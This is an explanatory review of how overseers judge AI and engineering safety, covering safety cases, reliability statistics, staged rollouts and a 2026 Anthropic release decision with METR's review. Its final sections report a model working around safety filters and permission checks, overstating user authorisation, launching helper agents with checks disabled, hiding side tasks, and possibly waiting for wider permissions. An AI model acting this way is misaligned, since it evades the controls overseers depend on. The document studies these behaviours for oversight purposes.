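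A safety case can help an overseer avoid relying on a claim that nobody can support with enough confidence. When the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its emergency shutdown software was required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. The regulators accepted the lower figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

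But nobody had stated how confident the regulators needed to be. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that if experts were fairly confident in one failure in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. "Fairly confident" would have to mean at least 99.91% confident under the worst-case formula.

### Arguments that confirm what everyone believes

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturers had finished a safety case for it the year before, which had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The official inquiry, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"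 because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the Nimrod inquiry, which he led. The Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Nimrod crews and engineers had no part in writing the case, and few knew that it existed. He criticises military safety cases in general as self-fulfilling prophecies, because the people writing them argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He also warns that people find large argument diagrams reassuring simply because they are complicated.

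Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" if their authors use them to think about risk. He recommended making them shorter, giving a major role to the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would not assume the equipment was safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator, not industry, to write the cases. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a regulator or the company that uses the model. A case written by the model's developer is more like the one the Nimrod's manufacturers wrote, which is one reason to want outside reviewers whose job is to find fault with it.

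Some AI researchers have similar worries. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also cite an objection by Bowen and others that a safety case requires only one compelling argument, after which the developer can stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misunderstands how safety engineers use the method, since a proper case begins during design and continues until the system goes out of use.

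They think AI developers share the misunderstanding. Most safety cases for advanced AI start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the argument.

Feakins and colleagues therefore propose that developers first identify hazards and record them in a log. Developers should remove each hazard if they can, reduce it if they can't, and name someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, a model may learn about chemical weapons from its training data. The developer can remove some of that material, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards for requests that still get through. The log records what the developer tried at each stage and who accepted the risk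 that remained.

This would address much of what went wrong with the Nimrod case, at least in principle. It helps less with scheming, because developers don't yet know which design decisions reliably prevent hidden aims. A safety case can also be poor even when good methods are available. The Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering, and the people who prepared it still missed an obvious fire hazard.

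### Numbers that nobody can justify

RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, which includes any death or a loss above $10 million. Barrett and colleagues split this risk equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, at 1 in 20,000 each. They then split the second share equally between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. The arithmetic is correct, but they list as an open defeater that they had no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure. They also hadn't assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

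Industries with more experience also use figures that are hard to support. Bishop and colleagues cite requirements of one failure per billion hours for some aircraft systems and one per trillion hours for some railway signals. They doubt anyone could be highly confident that a system meets such targets. DeepMind's reviewers add that even for ordinary software, no known method can demonstrate failure rates of about one in a billion by testing alone.

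One response is to avoid numbers. The reviewers of DeepMind's case rated the evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because any probabilities would have been highly subjective. Verbal ratings are more honest, but an overseer can't compare "weak confirmation" with a 1% threshold. A numerical threshold, however, can be too precise to apply. In the code-merging example, the overseer should refuse at 99% confidence and allow the merge at 99.01%, but no assessor could judge that difference.

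A number can still be useful as a target. RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 40,000 helps the company work out how many deliberately harmful changes its controls must catch, but it is not evidence that the agent is safe. Readers may mistake a target for an estimate, and marking which figures come from measurements can reduce this risk. The RobotCorp case marks the evidence for every new control on the agent's code as "to be gathered".

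### Whether the decision maker understands the case

In the past, writing a good safety case was a sign that someone understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this sign is no longer reliable, because teams work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement covering the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making.

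The decision maker must show they can explain the argument in their own words and predict how it would change, for instance if one test turned out to be wrong. They might also have to defend the case without help from AI or find the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. They can rely on experts for parts they don't understand if they explain why that trust is justified. They also keep a list of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. For example, an overseer may not need to know how the automated check works, but does need to know whether it misses the same flaws as the reviewers.

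Barrett and colleagues designed such tests for RobotCorp but haven't tried them on a decision maker, so nobody knows whether they improve decisions. A confident speaker might do well on them without understanding much. A chief executive who depends on several layers of experts may also struggle to show that each layer deserves trust.

The exercise did change the decision in their 12-week trial. The team had hoped to use DeepMind's safety case as part of RobotCorp's, but it relied on DeepMind's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm was also a hundred times the loss RobotCorp could accept, and many defeaters were still open. The team limited the agent to product code and added controls, including physical limits on the robots that would hold even if the code was bad. The team still lacked evidence that the controls would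 work, so RobotCorp's decision changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay to build and test the controls.

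## When does a record of safe operation justify allowing more?

A record of safe operation can justify allowing more of the same kind of work, in proportion to the length of the record, if the overseer already had good reason to trust the system. The record is much weaker evidence about a changed system or a new kind of work.

Overseers need records of safe operation because tests before release usually don't show that serious failures are rare enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem this creates for self-driving cars. Developers can resolve the remaining uncertainty only by putting many cars on the road, but that uncertainty is a reason not to approve them.

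### How much operation it takes

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some safety requirements, which they called "ultra-high", are too strict for anyone to confirm by watching a system run. One such requirement limits civil aircraft to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years. A system could be much worse than required and still pass any test of practical length.

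The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and concerns deaths on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, restate it. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car with exactly that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death when

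(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's total at more than 20 million self-driven miles as of 2020, about 7% of the RAND figure. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but these count as evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

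### Starting from a few stated beliefs

The RAND calculation leaves out everything the overseer knew before the first mile, such as how engineers designed and checked the car. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates these probabilities as the record grows. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor may have chosen for convenience.

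Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then considers all the priors that fit those beliefs and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favourable prior puts this 90% at exactly 100 times safer and the other 10% at a death rate just above the human one. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose, since it has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death. The safer car would almost certainly do so. After a clean record of that length, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human is

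(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%.

So 69 million miles are enough instead of 275 million. If the assessor's initial confidence were only 10%, the car would need 476 million. Stronger evidence from before the record began therefore reduces the miles required, but an assessor who overstates that evidence will require too few.

A record of safe operation also helps with the code-merging agent. The overseer was 99% confident that at most 1 in 10,000 merges would be bad, but the worst-case risk for the next merge was still 1.01%, just above the 1% threshold. That figure assumed that every merge would be bad if the claim were false, and a single good merge disproves that assumption. The table shows how the worst-case risk falls as clean merges accumulate.

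| Merges so far, none bad | Worst-case chance that the next one is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% |
| 1 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 0.010% |

The improvement is much smaller over a long stretch of use. Before any record, the worst-case chance of at least one bad merge in the next 1,000 is about 10.4%, and after 1,000 clean merges it is still 9.7%. The record removes most of the doubt about the claim, but the claim allows a rate of 1 bad merge in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that no amount of clean operation can support a better rate than the one the assessor was prepared to believe at the start.

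Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini give a case with more initial doubt in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. An assessor is 80% confident that a system has an accident in at most 1 in 100,000 uses. The system must then complete about 1,000 uses without an accident before the worst-case risk of the next use falls to 1 in 10,000.

These calculations assume that the overseer can recognise a failure soon after it happens, but a security flaw introduced by a merge may go unnoticed for six months.

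### After a failure

A single failure can destroy the value of a record. In the merge example, the overseer has stated only that the rate of bad merges is probably below 1 in 10,000. That belief allows for an agent that either never makes a bad merge or makes them often. One bad merge rules out the first possibility, so in the worst case the claim was false, and no number of good merges afterwards can restore it.

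To regain confidence after a failure, the assessor needs more detailed beliefs, for example that the failure rate is very low but not zero and almost certainly below some moderate limit. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how much operation is then needed for a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. The column for the complete prior treats every failure rate as equally likely. The last column uses only three facts from that prior.

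| Failures so far | Total demands needed, complete prior | Total demands needed, three stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

The tenfold difference in the top row comes entirely from details of the complete prior that the assessor may not be able to justify.

After a failure, developers might prefer to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result by Littlewood and David Wright that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious. Restarting also gives a bad system repeated chances to pass. If a system with an unacceptable failure rate has a 5% chance of completing the required run, and the developers restart after every failure, it has about a 51% chance of passing within 14 attempts.

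### Sizing each stage of a rollout

Companies often start with a small pilot and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how fast they can expand. In the paper, a "mishap" is whatever event the overseer wants to avoid, such as an accident.

1. The overseer sets the highest acceptable chance of a mishap in the next stage, say 5%.
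2. They state how confident they were, before any operation, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, say 92%.
3. The calculation assumes the worst about the remaining 8% and produces a multiple k, here about 5.
4. The system may operate for up to k times as long as its clean record. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon.
5. As clean operation lengthens the record, the overseer recalculates the horizon.

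The table shows how much initial confidence different multiples require.

| Next stage, as a multiple of the record | Confidence needed for a 5% limit | Confidence needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

When the next stage is as long as the record, the worst case is a fault that had a 50% chance of staying hidden so far and has a 50% chance of appearing in the next stage. If the overseer was initially 82% confident that the system had no fault, the chance of a mishap in the next stage is 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5), or just under 5%. For a stage 100 times as long as the record, the record adds almost nothing, and the overseer has to rely on their initial confidence.

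The multiple k applies to the amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. With k = 5, a clean year justifies five more years if the number of vehicles stays constant, but only about another year and a half if vehicles join at a steady rate from the start.

Bishop and colleagues give an example that could apply to vehicles in a mine. Five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. With the same five vehicles, that gives a horizon of ten years. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it from falling below 15.4 months. The slower start gives the overseer more time to notice a problem and react.

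One example, for self-driving cars on public roads, assumes 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and limits the chance of an accident to 10%. This gives k = 3, so a period of safe operation justifies three times as much again. One test car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months justify 39 more, or about 4.3 months for the nine cars. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the claimed accident rate adds only about one percentage point to the risk over 100 vehicle-months.

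An overseer can't use the rule to justify the first month, because without a record the horizon is zero and the worst-case chance of an accident is the full 20% of initial doubt, twice the limit. The overseer would need some other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over. The risks of later stages all come from the same doubt, so the total risk over the whole rollout is at most 20%, plus the small contribution from the claimed accident rate.

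The rule depends on engineers' initial confidence that a system has no faults, and engineers have been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues cite the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. They think substantial confidence in the absence of faults is plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close, but generally not for complex controls that rely on machine learning. With AI agents, it may therefore be more realistic to apply the rule to a simple checker that limits what the agent can do than to the agent itself. The record would then support a claim only about the harms the checker is designed to stop.

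### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner propose "positive trust balance", a less mathematical way out of the circular problem. Before release, the developer should show that the car's expected safety is acceptable, even though the uncertainty is still large enough to include unacceptable outcomes. The developer must also test as much as is practicable, follow sound engineering methods, have a strong safety culture, and monitor the cars and correct problems after release.

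Testing alone leaves so much doubt because it can miss rare dangers. Suppose a developer collects 100 million miles of road data. A dangerous situation that arises once per 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the data. If there are 100 different situations this rare, about 37 will be missing, and in use the cars will encounter one of them about every 2.7 million miles.

After release, the developer is supposed to investigate near misses and process failures without waiting for crashes. If near misses are much more common than crashes, they can expose a problem before many people get hurt. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers against accepting low quality at launch and counting on updates to fix it later.

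Confidence bootstrapping limits how far the cars may drive before the next review, while positive trust balance relies on the developer to react well to what it learns. An overseer can check a mileage limit more easily than a safety culture, but positive trust balance can cope with a system that changes and sometimes fails, which the simple version of bootstrapping can't. An overseer could combine the two by setting a numerical limit on each stage and treating near misses as an early warning. The overseer could even count serious near misses as mishaps, but then a single one would stop the expansion.

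Waymo had opened its self-driving car service to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They write that no systematic programme of independent testing exists yet, and that companies disclose little about their test procedures. They cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that ordinary driving deserves as much attention as the rare situations that worry Koopman and Wagner.

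Liu and colleagues propose a simulated test that needs far fewer miles. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent, then corrects for this in the results. If it makes sudden cut-ins 1,000 times as common, each crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic, but it applies to real roads only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

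### Checking the results as they come in

An overseer who monitors a rollout will check the data many times, but ordinary confidence intervals are designed for a single check. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the overseer calculates it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If they calculate it at ten evenly spaced points as data accumulate, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. An overseer who plans to expand the rollout as soon as the interval looks good enough is likely to act on one of the misses.

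Anytime-valid methods solve this by making all the intervals hold together. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a paper about testing explanations of how AI models work, gives a simple recipe for such a confidence sequence. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the total allowed error δ among all possible sample sizes, giving size n the share

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

With δ at 5%, the first observation gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on. The shares add up to exactly 5% however long the monitoring lasts. For results between 0 and 1, the interval after n observations extends

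√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

on each side of the average. After 1,000 observations this is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the corresponding interval at a fixed sample size. In exchange for the extra width, the overseer can stop or expand at any moment, for any reason, and the 95% still holds.

Bayesian calculations such as those for the merging agent don't need this correction if the assessor fixed the beliefs beforehand, but they depend on those beliefs.

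The same idea can help a developer decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. A simplified version of the method is a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that new kinds of failure occur in fewer than 1% of sessions. Each session without one multiplies the gambler's money by 1.01, and each session with one leaves 1% of it. If the true chance is 1% or more, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Once the money reaches $20, which takes about 300 sessions without a new kind of failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%.

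In this version, the gambler would lose nearly all their money after one new failure. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting points. This also suits a quantity that falls as testing uncovers more kinds of failure. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, their bound was tighter than a standard bound that is valid only at a single sample size.

A developer can use such a bound to judge when further testing is unlikely to reveal many new kinds of failure. The bound doesn't limit how often known failures recur, and the next new kind could be far more harmful than any so far. The basic method also assumes that test sessions come from the same source as later use, although an extension allows for known differences between them.

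### A changed system or a new setting

The strictest rule for reusing a record is to accept it only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 applies this rule to "proven in use" evidence. They consider it too harsh, because a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record is still relevant. But the overseer needs a reason to think the change did not make the system less safe, for example that the developer removed a known defect or added an independent safety monitor. The overseer can base their confidence on how often similar changes have reduced safety in the past.

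Zhao and colleagues return to the car with 69 million clean miles and ask how many more it needs after a move to a new city or an update. They find that even small doubts about the change add many miles to the requirement.

| Confidence that the new city or version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the assessor started with 90% confidence in a very ambitious safety target in the first city, but has only 80% confidence that the second city is no worse than the first. An overseer with direct evidence about the new version should use that as well.

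Zhao and colleagues show that, beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second. A nearly perfect record makes it more plausible that the first city is exceptionally safe, so the second could be worse by a wider margin.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive in summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as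 much as another 120 summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't show whether summer is more dangerous.

AI systems can change often. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) examines AI agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a drug product is equivalent to a reference product. It cites a case where replacing one Claude model with another raised an agent's false positive rate from 8.2% to 78.0%. Testing each new version separately at 95% confidence isn't enough, because the more bad versions are tested, the more likely it is that one passes by chance.

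Sun and colleagues set a lifetime budget for the chance of deploying a version with too many false approvals, here 0.5%. Each update gets a smaller share of the budget than the last, in the same proportions as the looks in a confidence sequence. They freeze each version and test it on newly simulated data, so developers can't tune it to old test cases. In two examples with a 5% limit on false approvals, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% when developers deployed every update unchecked. With the budget, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%.

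This works because Sun and colleagues can simulate any number of cases in which approval would be wrong. The guarantee covers only the kinds of cases they simulate. An overseer of the code-merging agent could similarly use planted flaws, if the planted flaws resemble those a new version would introduce.

A change in an agent's work can be harder to notice than an update to the agent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes anytime-valid monitoring that raises an alarm only when a shift harms performance, so harmless changes don't interrupt operation. It adds that nobody had yet applied such methods to the evidence used in AI governance. Expanding an agent's permissions can also change its work. An agent that behaved well while it could only propose merges has no record of how it behaves with permission to carry them out, and one with hidden aims might wait for that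 permission before acting on them.

### Linked failures and poor logs

Most of these calculations treat each use as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, but real failures often cluster. If an agent spends three months on routine changes, its 1,000 clean merges may be closer to one long test of easy work than to 1,000 separate tests.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how worst-case confidence in a system changes as clean uses accumulate, when the assessor has some doubt that those uses are independent. Confidence at first rises much as it would with independent uses, but eventually it falls and approaches zero. This happens because a very long clean run can become better evidence of a long stretch of easy conditions than of a safe system. The less the assessor doubts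 independence, the longer confidence stays close to what it would be without that doubt. An overseer can reduce this problem by making sure the record covers varied work, including the difficult kinds.

A different problem is that incomplete logs can lead an assessor to require far less new evidence after a failure than complete logs would. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record that it failed but not how. Suppose two assessors see one failure after about 900 billion correct decisions and want to regain 95% confidence. The assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions, while the other needs only about a thousandth as many, even though both use worst-case methods.

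The second assessor is too optimistic because the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred. One more failure may hardly change the overall rate, but it can be strong evidence against the monitor if that type was supposed to be almost impossible. The missing detail makes no difference when there are no failures. If there are any, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest resulting confidence.

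## What do developers and regulators rely on when they decide on a release?

Developers of the most capable AI models rely mainly on their own tests of whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe, and on their own judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. The tests mostly concern the model about to be released, but they produce averages over test tasks or expert ratings. Developers state few results that would block a release. Regulators mostly require developers to write down a procedure, follow it and report what they find.

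### Thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated the frameworks that twelve developers had published by then. The paper's ideal framework consists of measurable if-then rules. If a model's test results reach a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness, and the company pauses if they can't.

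The table summarises three frameworks, using OpenAI's April 2025 version and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version. Anthropic named the two people in the last column in 2025 and has since revised its policy.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at the threshold needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A stated dangerous ability, such as significant help with known biological weapons | Safeguards that keep the risk low | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
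| OpenAI | "High" capability, which makes an existing route to severe harm easier, or "Critical", which opens a new one | Sufficient safeguards before release, and for "Critical" during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, with alert thresholds set below them | A safety case that the company finds adequate | Internal governance bodies |

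Under each of these policies, a high test score makes safeguards compulsory but does not block a release by itself. People at the company then judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and that judgement could block the release. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Developers don't always wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did, and released it with the corresponding safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle doubt when safeguards are available, but it gives less protection at a threshold where nobody knows what safeguards would be enough.

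Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. It also publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and each system card explains how the new model changes the latest risk report.

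### One release, from evidence to decision

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to approved users. Version 5.2 followed on 9 November in the same two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

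Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It assessed four catastrophic risks for version 5.1.

| Question | Anthropic's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Can it significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons? | Possibly, so the company assumes it can | Real-time filters, access controls, a reward scheme for finding flaws and protection against theft of the model |
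| Can it replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind? | No, with some uncertainty | Extra limits on biology research anyway, as for the previous model |
| Could it act against its developer's wishes where that might lead to catastrophe? | Yes, but the risk is low | Continued monitoring |
| Does it speed up AI research so much that it could upset international security? | No | No special measures |

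Anthropic had set numerical thresholds for some tests of the first ability. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the threshold of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. These scores did not count against the release, because Anthropic had already assumed the model had this ability and put safeguards in place. The model scored far below the threshold on a third test, but Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real danger and plans to drop it.

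The question about rare experts depended much more on judgement. Specialists rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate exercise, biologists and people skilled at using language models worked together to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

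An overseer could read that exercise as a warning, since it suggests that the model makes up for much of the missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold because it rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only experts could catch. That conclusion may well be right, but no result had been set beforehand that would have settled the question.

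Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the next release. In a similar exercise with version 5.2, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but asks what number would have put it above, and calls such assessments "a function of vibes". He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before the model was released.

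### A bad result that changed nothing

Anthropic tested whether a variant of version 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to manipulate simulated people. The score fell within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models now score near the top of this test.

Both reasons are plausible, but they were as true before the test as after it, and they would apply equally to a reassuring result. If a developer would accept a low score as evidence of safety but set aside a high one, the test can't stop a release. An overseer could avoid this by having the developer state, before the test, which results it would accept and what each would change.

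Evidence from use has more effect on Anthropic's written assessment. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. When it then monitored version 5.1 internally, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. All these cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but a million outputs could still include almost 100 of them, plus any that the monitors missed. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks rather than pursue its own aims, and went ahead with the release.

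The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection. Test results for version 5.1 weaken this claim somewhat, since it was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks and at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but not as a reason to raise its risk estimate.

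Another claim, that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely, rests partly on experience with earlier models. Because the system has changed, that record can't show that the newest model is as well behaved. The risk report lists evaluation awareness and sudden changes in larger models among the limitations.

None of this evidence limits what can happen in a particular conversation. The tests measure the model's average or most dangerous behavior, and all but several used the final version. Those several used an earlier snapshot that did not refuse requests. Only the safeguards act on individual cases, because filters check requests as they arrive. In Fable 5, flagged questions went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of interactions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. For version 5.1, Anthropic accepted that the cybersecurity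 filters would block some harmless requests to keep a wider safety margin. The decision to release the model therefore depends on millions of later filter decisions, each of which could be wrong.

### When the estimate is close to the threshold

The fourth question in the table has an unusually clear threshold. Anthropic would treat a sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress, caused by AI, as a sign that the risk from automated research had become serious. In the public version of its August risk report, the company put the speed-up from AI below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

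METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models could plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

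METR also spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

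So Anthropic and METR could reach different conclusions about the threshold from nearly the same numbers. The answer depends on the choice of benchmarks, how much of the change is credited to AI, how long the change must last to count as "sustained", and who bears the burden of proof. A release gate of the kind that Chatrath and colleagues tested counts uncertainty against the system. If Anthropic had to show that the acceleration was below two on every reasonable analysis, the system would not pass, given METR's range. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated version 5.2 as having crossed the threshold.

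Crossing the threshold would not have meant that a catastrophe was likely, and METR's agreement that the risk was low matters more for the decision than the second decimal place of the measured result. Still, an early warning is useful only if people act on it before they are sure of the danger.

Release is also the wrong moment to control this risk, because a model speeds up research when the company uses it internally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic separately reviews models before deploying them internally, and for a model like this, that review is the more important decision.

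Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its overall judgement. Its review of the August report appeared almost four months after the date that report covers. By then version 5.1 had been out for two months, and version 5.2 followed four days later. METR had separately tested version 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic considered the results consistent with its own.

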